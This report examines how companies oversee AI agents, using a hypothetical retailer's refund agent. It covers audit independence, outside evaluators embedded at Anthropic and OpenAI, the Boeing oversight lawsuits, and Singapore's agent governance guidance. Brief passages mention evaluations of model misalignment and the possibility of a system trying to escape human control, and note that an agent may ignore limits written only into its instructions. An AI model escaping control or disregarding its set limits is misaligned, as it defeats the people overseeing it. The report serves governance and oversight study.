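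The Global Internal Audit Standards address that through rules on objectivity. They presume auditors aren't objective about an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. The rules on advice are more lenient. If internal audit has advised on something it now has to examine, its head must confirm that the advice doesn't compromise the work and choose suitable people to do it. If the head of internal audit also runs something outside auditing, the board needs another source of assurance about it, such as an outside firm.

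These rules answer much of the objection but not all of it. An auditor who writes the definition of a wrong refund doesn't become impartial about it after a year, and the definition could stay in use for five. Advice can also easily turn into responsibility. If everyone on the design team defers to the auditor, the auditor has in effect made the decision. An audit department of three people may also have nobody else to send.

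It would be safer if the head of customer service and the finance department decided on the definitions and signed them, and the company kept the auditors' comments on file. Someone who took no part in setting the definitions would later test the record, checking the definitions as well as the sums. For the refunds, that person would only need to ask how the company finds out about an overpayment when the customer doesn't report it.

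Internal auditors seem comfortable working closely with risk managers. The IIA reports that 80% of respondents to *Collaboration Without Compromise*, the survey of audit and risk professionals discussed earlier, saw no risk to internal audit's independence from responsibilities shared between the second and third lines. But the respondents were largely judging their own arrangements, as the banks were in their self-ratings, and auditors who have lost some objectivity may not notice the loss.

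### Confidence in reports and control over agents

Combined assurance could make directors and investors more confident in what they read, or it could help a company catch more errors. It can do one without the other, so whether it works depends on which it is meant to do. Its effect on errors is much harder to measure than its effect on confidence.

Decaux and Sarens published case studies in 2015 of how companies put combined assurance into practice. Such studies describe the practical difficulties well, but they can't establish how many errors the same companies would have caught without combined assurance.

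In 2019, Zhou, Simnett and Hoang used existing (archival) data to evaluate combined assurance as a way to make companies' reports more credible. Such data can cover many companies, but those that adopt combined assurance may have been better run to begin with. Even a strong association between combined assurance and investors' behaviour would not show that the companies' controls had improved.

An experiment avoids the problem of better-run companies because the researchers decide who sees which report. Hoang and Phang ran one in 2021 to study how combined assurance affects investors' judgements. This method is well suited to testing whether a description of combined assurance makes a report seem more reliable. But it measures readers' reactions, and readers can come to trust a report more even if the company has caught no more errors.

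So this research is more useful to a company that wants investors to believe its reports than to one that wants to catch bad refunds. The IIA, which represents internal auditors, makes a similar case for combined assurance, arguing that a well-run integrated plan can increase the board's confidence in its decisions. This helps only if the confidence is justified. A board that wrongly believes someone is checking refunds on orders with several items is worse off than a board that knows nobody is checking them.

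A company could directly test how combined assurance affects control. The retailer's staff could send 50 deliberately wrong refunds to test accounts and count how many its reviewers found within a month. If they found 15 before the retailer combined its checks and 35 out of 50 similar refunds afterwards, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance. It could still have another cause, such as newly trained reviewers, but it would be better evidence than a survey in which directors said they felt better informed.

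Few organisations have mature practices to study yet. Even among the webinar audience that Wolters Kluwer polled, 60% of organisations hadn't started on integrated assurance or were at an early stage, and only 9% described their efforts as mature.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

A company can avoid having auditors judge their own work by bringing in people who had no part in it. Two AI developers began doing this on a new scale in autumn 2026. Their assessors study advanced AI models, which is very different from auditing refunds, but they had to settle the same questions any outside auditor faces about access, payment and who may change the report.

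Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, would receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says it wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It also wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the six METR staff can publish their conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. However, Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

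OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

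Two of the assessors have described their terms in detail. The research lab Transluce did so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the main points of Apollo's agreement, as does a public statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
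|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six weeks | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | A handful of models and selected internal tests; OpenAI decides on further requests | Selected models, data and staff |
| Limits on publication | No veto | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Nothing based on talks with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
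| What the company may redact | Certain sensitive information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

METR's recent work shows how much a right to redact can matter even when the company can't stop publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older, stricter terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the METR researchers had based the review solely on an internal report, so they had little confidential information to reveal.

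Two weeks later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which it had seen far more. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep information from competitors. Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted, though, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

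METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Transluce will list what access it asked OpenAI for and what OpenAI refused. It may also state publicly whether redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access. Internal auditors could report in a similar way. The retailer's auditors, for example, could tell the audit committee which records management had withheld, and give it their full report even if other readers received a shorter one.

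An outside evaluator isn't necessarily independent. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, but acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). An evaluator with that much at stake has a reason to stay on good terms with its client. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff.

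Goodfire's role is closer to that of the auditor who joins the design team. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug a training run, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but Goodfire would be a poor choice to judge later whether the debugging had succeeded.

Assessors may also have nothing firm enough to audit. The researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that AI companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). The retailer's auditors can check past refunds more easily, by comparing what the agent paid with what the customer was due. But if the vendor promises that its next model will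 handle refunds as safely as the present one, they will have much less to check that promise against.

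## Boeing's board and the legal duty to have a reporting system

Combined assurance is optional, but some directors have a legal duty to find out what is happening in their companies. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who in bad faith fail to set up a reporting system or ignore warnings from the one they have. Two lawsuits against Boeing's directors, neither involving AI agents, show how this works and what judges look for in a company's records. In the first, the board had almost no reporting on aircraft safety, and in the second it had a great deal.

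### The Caremark rule

The duty takes its name from a 1996 case about the healthcare company Caremark. Directors can be personally liable in two situations:

- They "utterly failed" to set up any system of reporting or controls.
- They set one up but consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring clear signs of trouble, which lawyers call red flags.

Matera (2026) observes in *Algorithmic Oversight* that the doctrine has always been structured around information. Directors are also liable only if they acted in bad faith, which means they knew they were not doing their job, so even gross negligence is not enough.

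Shareholders also face a procedural obstacle. The loss is the company's, so the board normally decides whether to sue. To sue without first asking the board, shareholders must state specific facts suggesting that most directors can't judge the matter impartially, for example because they are likely to be liable themselves.

The judge in the Caremark case called the claim that directors failed in their duty of oversight "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, according to *Duty of Oversight* (2026). Yehonatan Shiman wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that a July 2025 case against Meta's leaders was perhaps the first such case against a public company's director to reach trial. A few claims do get past the first stage. In January 2026 the court let one about sexual misconduct proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup*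 (2026).

### Listeria in the ice cream

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court applied the rule to a company's central risks. Listeria had contaminated some of Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream. Three customers died, and the company recalled all its products and closed its factories for months, according to a summary on Mondaq.

Blue Bell's managers reported to the board on operations, but they decided whether to include food safety. According to a summary on JD Supra, the court held that this was not enough for a risk that was "essential and mission critical". The board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it. Managers had received alarming reports before the outbreak, but the minutes did not show that the directors saw them.

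### What Boeing's directors heard about safety

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. Shareholders then sued Boeing's directors and officers (*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*). Vice Chancellor Zurn (2021) had to decide only whether the case could continue, so she took the shareholders' detailed allegations as true.

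Boeing had an annual process called Enterprise Risk Visibility, which collected the main risks from all business units for senior management and the board. It concentrated on production and finance and did not specifically cover aircraft safety. Its results helped internal auditors choose what to examine, so they didn't emphasise aircraft safety either. A combined report on AI agents would have the same gap if nobody entered the main risk at the start.

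Engineers and factory managers knew about safety problems. Boeing's main internal process for handling these problems, the Safety Review Board, was run by middle managers and had no link to the directors. In the summer of 2018, a manager at the 737 factory warned that he was hesitant about putting his own family on a Boeing aircraft. Neither his complaint nor any similar one reached the directors.

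After the first crash, the directors depended on what the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, chose to send them. He sent his first message a week later. In it he assured them that the fleet was safe, but he did not mention MCAS. Boeing had meanwhile assessed the risk of catastrophe as unacceptably high unless it changed the software. The board held its first call about the crash 25 days after it happened. Attendance was optional, and nobody took minutes. In February 2019 the directors decided to delay any internal investigation, and the second aircraft crashed less than a month later.

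### Why the claim survived

Zurn found that the facts closely resembled those at Blue Bell. No committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board did not discuss it regularly, and no rule required managers to report on it. Managers received warnings but did not pass them to the board. She let the claim against the directors proceed on the grounds that the board had no system for reporting on safety and that, even if it had one, it ignored the first crash.

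The directors argued that they had followed the aircraft's certification by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Zurn replied that meeting a regulator's requirements did not show that the board itself was monitoring safety. By the same reasoning, a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, would probably not be enough to show that a board oversaw the company's AI agents.

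The parties settled in November 2021, so no court found the directors liable. According to *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), the settlement included a $237.5 million payment to Boeing itself. The company also agreed to report regularly to the board on safety and to have at least three directors with relevant expertise.

### The second Boeing case

In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off another 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet. Shareholders sued again, but this time the board had been receiving regular safety reports for years.

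| | First case (2018 crash) | Second case (2024 accident) |
|---|---|---|
| Committee for aircraft safety | None | At least 23 meetings between January 2022 and July 2024 |
| Safety at board meetings | Often not mentioned | Discussed at every meeting |
| Employees' safety complaints | No route to the board | Regular updates on the complaints programme |
| First response to the accident | An optional call after 25 days | The safety committee met within a day |
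| Ruling on the directors | Claim proceeded (2021) | Claim dismissed (August 2026) |

The shareholders filled 95 pages of their complaint with routine reports to the board and argued that nearly every one contained a red flag. Zurn disagreed. A red flag must clearly show that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm, and concern the kind of problem that later caused the damage. She warned that the shareholders' approach could turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty".

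Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026) read the Boeing ruling as confirming that Caremark claims are hard to bring (*Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*). Yim, Cohen and colleagues go further and suggest that it reduces directors' potential liability (*Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*).

Better reporting protected the directors, but it didn't prevent the accident. Workers had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and never put the bolts back. They didn't record the removal, so nobody could have found it later by searching the company's data. A retailer has the same weakness if its agent can send a payment without logging it, even if the rest of its records are well linked.

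### Officers have the duty too

The 2021 ruling left open whether officers, the senior executives who run a company from day to day, also have this duty. The Delaware Court of Chancery decided that they do in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023). Shareholders had accused McDonald's head of human resources of consciously ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment, according to *Court of Chancery Declines to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Derivative Claims* by Millard, Frank and colleagues. The duty makes sense for officers because a board can learn about most problems only if officers report them.

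Young Conaway's *Distressed Governance Tracker* (2023) notes that an officer's duty may be narrower than a director's and cover only the officer's own part of the business. The executive in charge of the retailer's customer service might therefore have to tell the board about serious problems with the refund agent. The accountable owner in the shared record could be a more junior manager who isn't legally an officer, so naming an owner doesn't necessarily settle who is liable.

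The McDonald's shareholders established the principle but recovered nothing from these claims. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claims against the directors in March 2023 and later dismissed the claim against the officer because the shareholders had not first asked the board to sue (the Delaware Court of Chancery's order).

### When an agent would be central enough

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by May 2026 (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*), and none appears to have done so since. Earlier cases still suggest how a judge might approach one. The risks at Blue Bell and Boeing were central to the business, subject to outside regulation and dangerous to the public.

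The refund agent would probably not qualify. It might overpay by $56,000 a year, which a large retailer can easily afford. Overpaying is also a business risk, and Delaware judges very rarely hold directors liable for those because they don't want to second-guess commercial decisions. Directors are more likely to be held liable if the agent refuses refunds that consumer law guarantees, since they have no discretion to break the law.

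An online lender whose agents decide nearly all its loan applications would be much closer to Boeing's position. Lending is its whole business, and the law forbids it to discriminate. If the agents approved too many bad loans, a court would probably treat the losses as a business risk. But if the agents rejected applicants because of race, and the board had no way to hear about it, shareholders would have a much stronger claim. An agent's importance therefore depends on which decisions it makes, and a company with hundreds of minor agents may have none that is central.

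Bongiorno and colleagues point out that how an AI system reaches its decisions is often hard to understand, which makes the system harder to monitor and incidents harder to diagnose. This might excuse a board for failing to predict a mistake, but it is a poor excuse for having no record of what the agent did, because a company can log payments and rejected applications without understanding the model.

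Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* argues that a patchwork of oversight at the operations level is not sufficient and that boards need a view of AI risk across the whole company. This goes further than the court rulings, which don't require unified reporting. Marchand and the Boeing cases require directors to try to get information about central risks but leave them wide discretion over how. Six separate reports could satisfy a judge if the important facts reached the board, so a company would have to justify linking them by showing that the combined report is useful.

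### Who can demand the records

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect a company's books and records before they sue. In the first Boeing case, shareholders obtained more than 44,100 documents, totalling over 630,000 pages. Zurn considered it reasonable to infer that evidence in the directors' favour did not exist if it was not among these documents.

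Delaware narrowed this right in March 2025. Shareholders now normally get formal documents, such as minutes and the materials directors received for their decisions, and must meet a stricter test to see anything else. *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) reports that Zurn ruled in 2025 that shareholders can't use the wider disclosure process (discovery) to prepare their complaint, which makes these records more important. Shareholders could therefore probably inspect a unified report that the retailer's board used to make a decision, but not the forty thousand agent logs behind it. If the case survived dismissal, they could ask for the relevant logs through discovery. Regulators and customers who sue have their own ways of getting them.

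Companies can't avoid this just by sending awkward facts to their lawyers. Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, but not the underlying facts, a distinction the US Supreme Court drew in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* in 1981. If the retailer's lawyer advises that the company may owe money to customers whose refunds were too small, that advice is probably privileged, but the log of those refunds isn't, even if the retailer attaches a copy to its letter to the lawyer.

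Putting a matter in a legal update doesn't guarantee secrecy either. Boeing's decision to delay its investigation appeared in an addendum to the board's minutes that summarised an update from the company's top lawyer. Zurn quoted it in her public opinion without ruling on whether it was privileged. A company that shows privileged analysis to outside auditors may also lose the privilege, but withholding the analysis leaves the auditors with less to check.

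### A full record or a sparing one

The argument for keeping few records is that opponents will use whatever a company writes down. Boeing's shareholders took their 95 pages from the reports its board had asked for, and the second case lasted more than 20 months before the court dismissed it. A separate federal lawsuit accusing Boeing of misleading investors survived an early attempt to dismiss it and was still pending in August 2026. In such cases, records can either "shield or expose a company", as Akerman's *Operational AI Washing* puts it.

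Five days after the second crash, the director Arthur Collins proposed devoting a whole board meeting to quality. He later recalled that every board meeting at another company he had served began with product safety. Zurn cited his emails as direct evidence that the directors knew what they should have been doing. Anyone who reads that may hesitate to email a similar suggestion, however sensible, because it could become evidence.

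Zurn wrote that even without those emails, the missing committee, discussions and reports supported an inference of bad faith. In the second case, the directors won largely because the company could produce years of safety reports and minutes. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) therefore advises boards to record, at the time, how they deal with the risks reported to them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) says companies should write these documents in a form they can give to shareholders.

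Withholding records can also make a company's position worse. In 2016, a Boeing pilot wrote that he had unknowingly lied to regulators about MCAS. Boeing gave his messages to prosecutors in February 2019 but not to the FAA until October, and the FAA demanded an explanation for the delay.

The full record looks safer, at least for oversight claims, provided that somebody acts on it. It should contain what the agent did, who knew, and what they decided, but not speculation about legal liability. Lawyers can keep their advice separately. The retailer can delete routine logs after a set period, but it must stop deleting relevant ones once it expects a lawsuit. The record is most dangerous if it contains a warning and no response, because a customer who received too little could use it to show that the retailer knew about the fault.

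### One fact in a long report

Directors can be poorly informed even with a full record, because they have little time. In December 2018, at its first formal meeting after the first crash, Boeing's board set aside five minutes for eight "watch items" and another five for a four-page legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. Shorter papers would hardly have helped, since the board had given the subject almost no time. In April 2019, after the second crash, the board spent about two and a quarter hours on the 737 MAX.

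By the time of the door plug accident, the board had the opposite problem, because it was receiving a great many reports. The compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 mentioned that Boeing had received letters of investigation and other formal notices from the FAA. Some of the FAA's actions since 2019 had concerned Boeing's policy on removing parts, and the door plug came off after workers removed bolts without recording it. But the shareholders could not show that the directors knew what the letters were about. Nobody can say whether a clearer report would have prevented the accident, but a director who reads only that the regulator has sent letters has no reason to ask about removed parts.

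The 2023 report also stated that problems with employees wrongly certifying work as finished had stayed steady since 2021, and that Boeing's efforts had not yet brought meaningful improvement. It described training, analysis and better communication at length, and Zurn reasonably saw a management team working on the problem. A director might have wanted the report to begin by stating that three years of work had changed little.

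Boeing's lawyers argued that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". Their legal point applies equally to reports on agents. If the retailer has 12 agents and reports on all six links for each, its directors receive 72 entries. At the pace of Boeing's watch items, going through them would take 45 minutes, with no time to discuss the one that mattered.

A single page of matters that need a decision would serve the directors better. They might read, for example, that the refund agent overpays on orders with several items, that this could cost $56,000 a year, that no control covers it, and that the head of customer service can pause the agent. They could look up the individual cases in the shared record.

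Whoever writes that page can keep important facts from the board, as Muilenburg did when he left MCAS out of his first message. The board should therefore set some rules for the page that managers can't waive. For example, the page would have to list every letter from a regulator, with its subject, and any fault that had not improved after two quarters. Boeing now requires that its board or safety committee be told of significant safety incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as reasonably practicable. An auditor could also check a sample of what managers left off the page and tell the directors if any of it should have been included.

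## Singapore's rules for companies that deploy agents

Delaware's courts leave directors to decide how to keep themselves informed. Two agencies in Singapore give much more detail on what a company should know about its AI agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) publishes a voluntary framework for any organisation that uses agents. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, has issued guidelines on AI risk for the firms it supervises. A retailer that followed this advice would know a good deal about its refund agent's limits, reviewers and actions, but would still have to work out how to connect them to financial results.

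### The framework's four parts

IMDA published version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in May, after receiving comments from more than 60 companies, and updated it in June. The framework doesn't include a form for companies to fill in, so the last column of this table shows what its advice would mean for the refund agent.

| Part | What a company should do | What the retailer would record |
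|---|---|---|
| Assess and bound the risks upfront | Judge what the agent can do, whether its actions can be undone and how freely it decides, then set limits | The agent's tools and permissions, its risk rating and the $200 limit |
| Make humans meaningfully accountable | Divide responsibilities inside and outside the company, and keep human review effective | Who owns the agent's use, what the vendor has promised, and each reviewer's decisions and speed |
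| Implement technical controls and processes | Test the agent, release it gradually, monitor it and manage changes | Test results for each version, a log of each step, alerts and changes |
| Enable end-user responsibility | Inform the people who deal with the agent and train those who work with it | What customers were told, whom they can contact and which staff had training |

The framework includes short case studies that illustrate its advice. Companies supplied them, and IMDA invites more companies to submit examples of responsible use, which helps explain why none of the cases describes a loss caused by an agent. Dayos, an automation company, reports that replacing its IT ticketing system with an agent cut its licence costs by $121,000 a year, but doesn't report how many tickets the agent got wrong.

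### What the agent can do and undo

IMDA distinguishes an agent's "action-space" from its autonomy. The action-space is what the agent can do, given its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how freely it decides what to do, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. The refund agent has a small action-space, because it can only look things up, write to customers and send payments, but it has a lot of autonomy for refunds of up to $200. The retailer should record both because they call for different remedies. It can remove a tool to shrink the action-space, or require more approvals to reduce autonomy.

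The possible harm also depends on whether the agent handles sensitive data, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. Mistakes are more likely if the task is complex, the agent reads material from outside the company, or an outside supplier runs the agent. IMDA gives no weights for these factors, so two companies could rate the same agent differently.

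Dayos scored each type of IT ticket for severity, reversibility and how realistic it would be for a person to review each step. The scores put the tickets into three tiers:

- The agent handles 60% of tickets, such as password resets and access requests, without an engineer. A reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.
- For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent finds the likely cause and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve.
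- The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes and the release of new software.

This connects risks with controls well, because anyone who asks why an engineer must approve a repair can look up the score. But Dayos describes every action in the lowest tier as reversible, which seems too optimistic. If the agent gives the wrong person access to a folder, an engineer can withdraw the access in seconds, but the person may already have read the files. The record should therefore show whether the company can undo the consequences as well as the action.

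Refunds have the same problem. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need human approval, but it also describes arrangements that require approval only for payments above a set amount. The retailer could ask the customer with the broken lamp to return $140, but many customers would ignore such a request, and sending thousands of them would be expensive and reduce customers' goodwill.

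OCBC, a Singapore bank, chose a much more restricted design. At its private banking subsidiary, agents read tax filings, company reports and property documents, then draft a memo on where a client's wealth came from. They start only when a set workflow triggers them, and they can't accept a client. Staff check the work at critical points and approve the final memo.

These limits prevent the agents from doing much harm directly, but they make the bank dependent on its reviewers. If a draft leaves out a suspicious payment, a reviewer who reads only the draft won't notice. OCBC aimed to make the analysis more consistent and save staff time, but rechecking every source document would use up much of the time saved.

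### An identity for each agent

IMDA recommends that each agent have a unique identity, issued by a central system that also tracks its permissions. The log should show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular person. The retailer could use the agent's identity as a common identifier across its separate records.

IMDA would accept an identity linked to a human user, a department or a supervising agent, so it doesn't have to lead to a named person. The retailer could satisfy this by entering "customer service", which wouldn't tell a director whom to call. A company that wants an accountable owner for every agent has to add that requirement itself.

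One rule of thumb in the framework is that nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. If a clerk may approve refunds of up to $100, an agent acting for that clerk shouldn't be able to pay $180. This is simple when one agent acts for one clerk, but IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems work poorly when an agent acts for several people with different permissions or creates other agents to do part of its work.

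### Who is responsible inside and outside the company

IMDA gives an example that divides the internal work among four groups. Senior leaders set the goals and the permitted uses, product teams build, test and monitor the agent, cybersecurity teams protect it, and users follow the company's policies and report problems. The example doesn't include finance, compliance or internal audit. A company can add them, but one that copied the example as it stands would have little second-line oversight of risk and compliance, and no internal audit as a third line.

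PwC Singapore's case study is more helpful here. The accounting firm uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" answers for responsible use and makes sure human oversight is in place. A technology risk team advises on controls, and the development team maintains the system and watches for changes to the model. Staff must check a draft before using it. At the retailer, the head of customer service could be the use case owner. Naming someone to watch for model changes would also fill the row that nobody covered in the retailer's assurance map.

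IMDA suggests that a company's contracts with its vendors cover security, performance and data protection. The company should also ask its vendor for a log of the agent's tool calls and a separate identity for each agent. A small retailer may not have the bargaining power to get these. In that case, IMDA suggests narrowing what the agent does, for example by letting it only propose refunds, which a clerk then pays.

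### Tests, logs and changes

IMDA wants companies to test before launch whether the agent completes the task, follows company policy, asks for approval when it should and calls the right tools in the right order. They should examine the whole sequence of steps, because an agent can send the customer a polite and accurate message but pay the wrong amount. They should also repeat the tests with small variations to see whether the results are stable.

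IMDA prefers limits built into software to limits written into the agent's instructions, which the agent may not follow. A rule such as "Refunds above $200 need approval" looks the same in a list of controls whether the payment system enforces it or the agent has only been told to follow it, so the shared record should specify which is the case. For fuller lists of controls, IMDA refers companies to other documents, including the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework from GovTech, the government's technology agency.

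The case closest to the refund agent comes from Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company that uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that lists the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks any action outside these terms, and a tamper-proof log records every step, including blocked actions. An auditor could use the log to trace a payment back to the limits that applied to it and the person who set them.

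Terminal 3 sells secure data processing, so its case study also advertises its product. The payment limits in the case study have the same weakness as the retailer's. The maximum transfer is total base salaries plus a margin. If salaries came to $1 million and the margin was 5%, errors of up to $50,000 could go through, just as a $180 refund for a $40 lamp fits under a $200 limit.

IMDA recommends that, once the agent is in use, companies log high-risk actions first and make sure nobody can delete the record of a failure. A permanent record could conflict with a customer's right to have personal data erased. Terminal 3 partly avoids this conflict by giving its agent reference numbers instead of names and bank details. The retailer could do the same to keep customers' addresses out of the permanent log.

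IMDA also wants companies to define which changes trigger a new review. A new model may need a full review, while a "minor" change, such as refining the agent's instructions, may need only a light one. This distinction is risky because rewording alone made many models do worse in the tests by Rabanser and colleagues. It would be safer to rerun the old refund cases after changes to the wording as well as the model, and base the level of review on the results.

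### What customers and staff should know

Customers should know that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do, how the company uses their data and which person to contact if something goes wrong. Workday, a maker of business software, gives users factsheets about its human resources agents. The factsheets say, for example, that the agents can review candidates against a job's requirements but can't make hiring decisions or start changes to employees' records. An auditor could check such statements against the list of each agent's permissions.

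Employees who work with agents need training in how the agents fail. IMDA also warns that people may lose skills when agents take over routine tasks, and that a company may then struggle if the agents stop working. The loss of skills could affect reviewers long before the agents stop working, because a clerk who has never calculated by hand the refund on an order with several items is less likely to see that $180 is wrong.

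### Why a low override rate can mislead

People may also stop checking the agent's work. IMDA calls this tendency to trust an automated system too much "automation bias", and it is a particular problem when the system has worked well in the past. A reviewer who has approved 300 correct refunds in a row is unlikely to study the next one closely.

IMDA therefore suggests that companies track the override rate and the time people take over each review. A low rate may mean that reviewers approve without checking, and very short times may indicate fatigue or too much trust. But a good agent would also produce a low rate. The following example, in which reviewers never reject a correct refund, shows why the rate can't distinguish careless reviewers from a good agent.

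| | Good agent, careful reviewers | Poor agent, careless reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong refunds among them | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong refunds that reviewers reject | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong refunds that reviewers approve | 0 | 80 |

The override rate is the agent's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers notice. A 2% error rate with every error noticed gives the same 2% override rate as a 10% error rate with only 20% of errors noticed. If each wrong refund is $140 too high, the careless reviewers in the second case approve $11,200 in overpayments, but a director who sees only the override rate can't tell the two cases apart. To do that, the retailer needs an independent measure of how many errors reviewers miss, such as a second check on a sample of approved refunds.

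Changes in the rate are just as hard to interpret. If it rises from 2% to 5%, the agent may have got worse, or the reviewers may have just completed a training course.

Review times add some evidence of whether reviewers are checking cases, and they are most useful when the company compares easy cases with hard ones. Four seconds may be enough to approve a refund for a single lamp with a clear photograph, but it is too short to compare three items with an order. A reviewer who spends four seconds on each probably isn't checking the harder case. Long times are less informative because the reviewer may have left the case open while doing something else.

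IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from everyone else's. This check could catch a reviewer who approves everything, but if almost everyone on the team does that, it would instead flag the one who reads the cases. A minimum override rate would be worse, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting correct refunds.

Companies also have to decide what counts as a review. Tencent, the Chinese technology company, says its coding agent CodeBuddy can read files freely but needs approval to change them, and that approval lasts for one session. Approval to run a type of command can be permanent for a project, although CodeBuddy asks again if a later command looks suspicious. This spares engineers constant interruptions, but one approval may then cover hundreds of later actions that nobody reviewed, so the override rate covers only the first action.

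Careless approvals can also affect the agent itself. X0PA, which sells recruitment software, lets recruiters override its agents' recommendations and says their feedback can help refine the system. If a company treats an approval as proof that the agent was right, reviewers who approve everything could teach the agent to repeat its mistakes.

None of the companies in the framework reports its override rate or review times, so a retailer with a 2% override rate can't use the case studies to judge whether that is unusual.

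### What the central bank expects of financial firms

MAS supervises banks, so its guidelines are harder for them to ignore than IMDA's framework. It issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that firms can adapt their approach to their own risks.

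Tan (2026) reports in *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* that the board and senior management should oversee AI risks with clear accountabilities and set a risk appetite, meaning how much risk the firm is willing to accept. The retailer's board, for example, might accept overpayments by its refund agent of up to $20,000 a quarter. The estimated loss of $56,000 a year, or $14,000 a quarter, would then be within the limit, and the board could reasonably decide to do nothing. But it can make that decision only if somebody measures the overpayments, so a risk appetite stated in money gives a company a reason to connect its agent's errors to its accounts.

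The draft that MAS published in November 2025 called for an accurate and comprehensive inventory of a firm's AI uses, according to Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026). Such an inventory lists use cases rather than agents. A single entry for "customer refunds" could cover several agents, so the firm would have to list each agent and its versions under that entry.

The draft also proposed rating each use on three dimensions:

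- Impact is the harm that would follow if the AI failed or someone misused it. For the refund agent, this is modest.
- Complexity comes from the technology, its novelty or the data. An agent that chooses its own steps would probably rate high.
- Reliance depends on how much people are involved in the process or oversee it. It is high for refunds under $200, which nobody approves.

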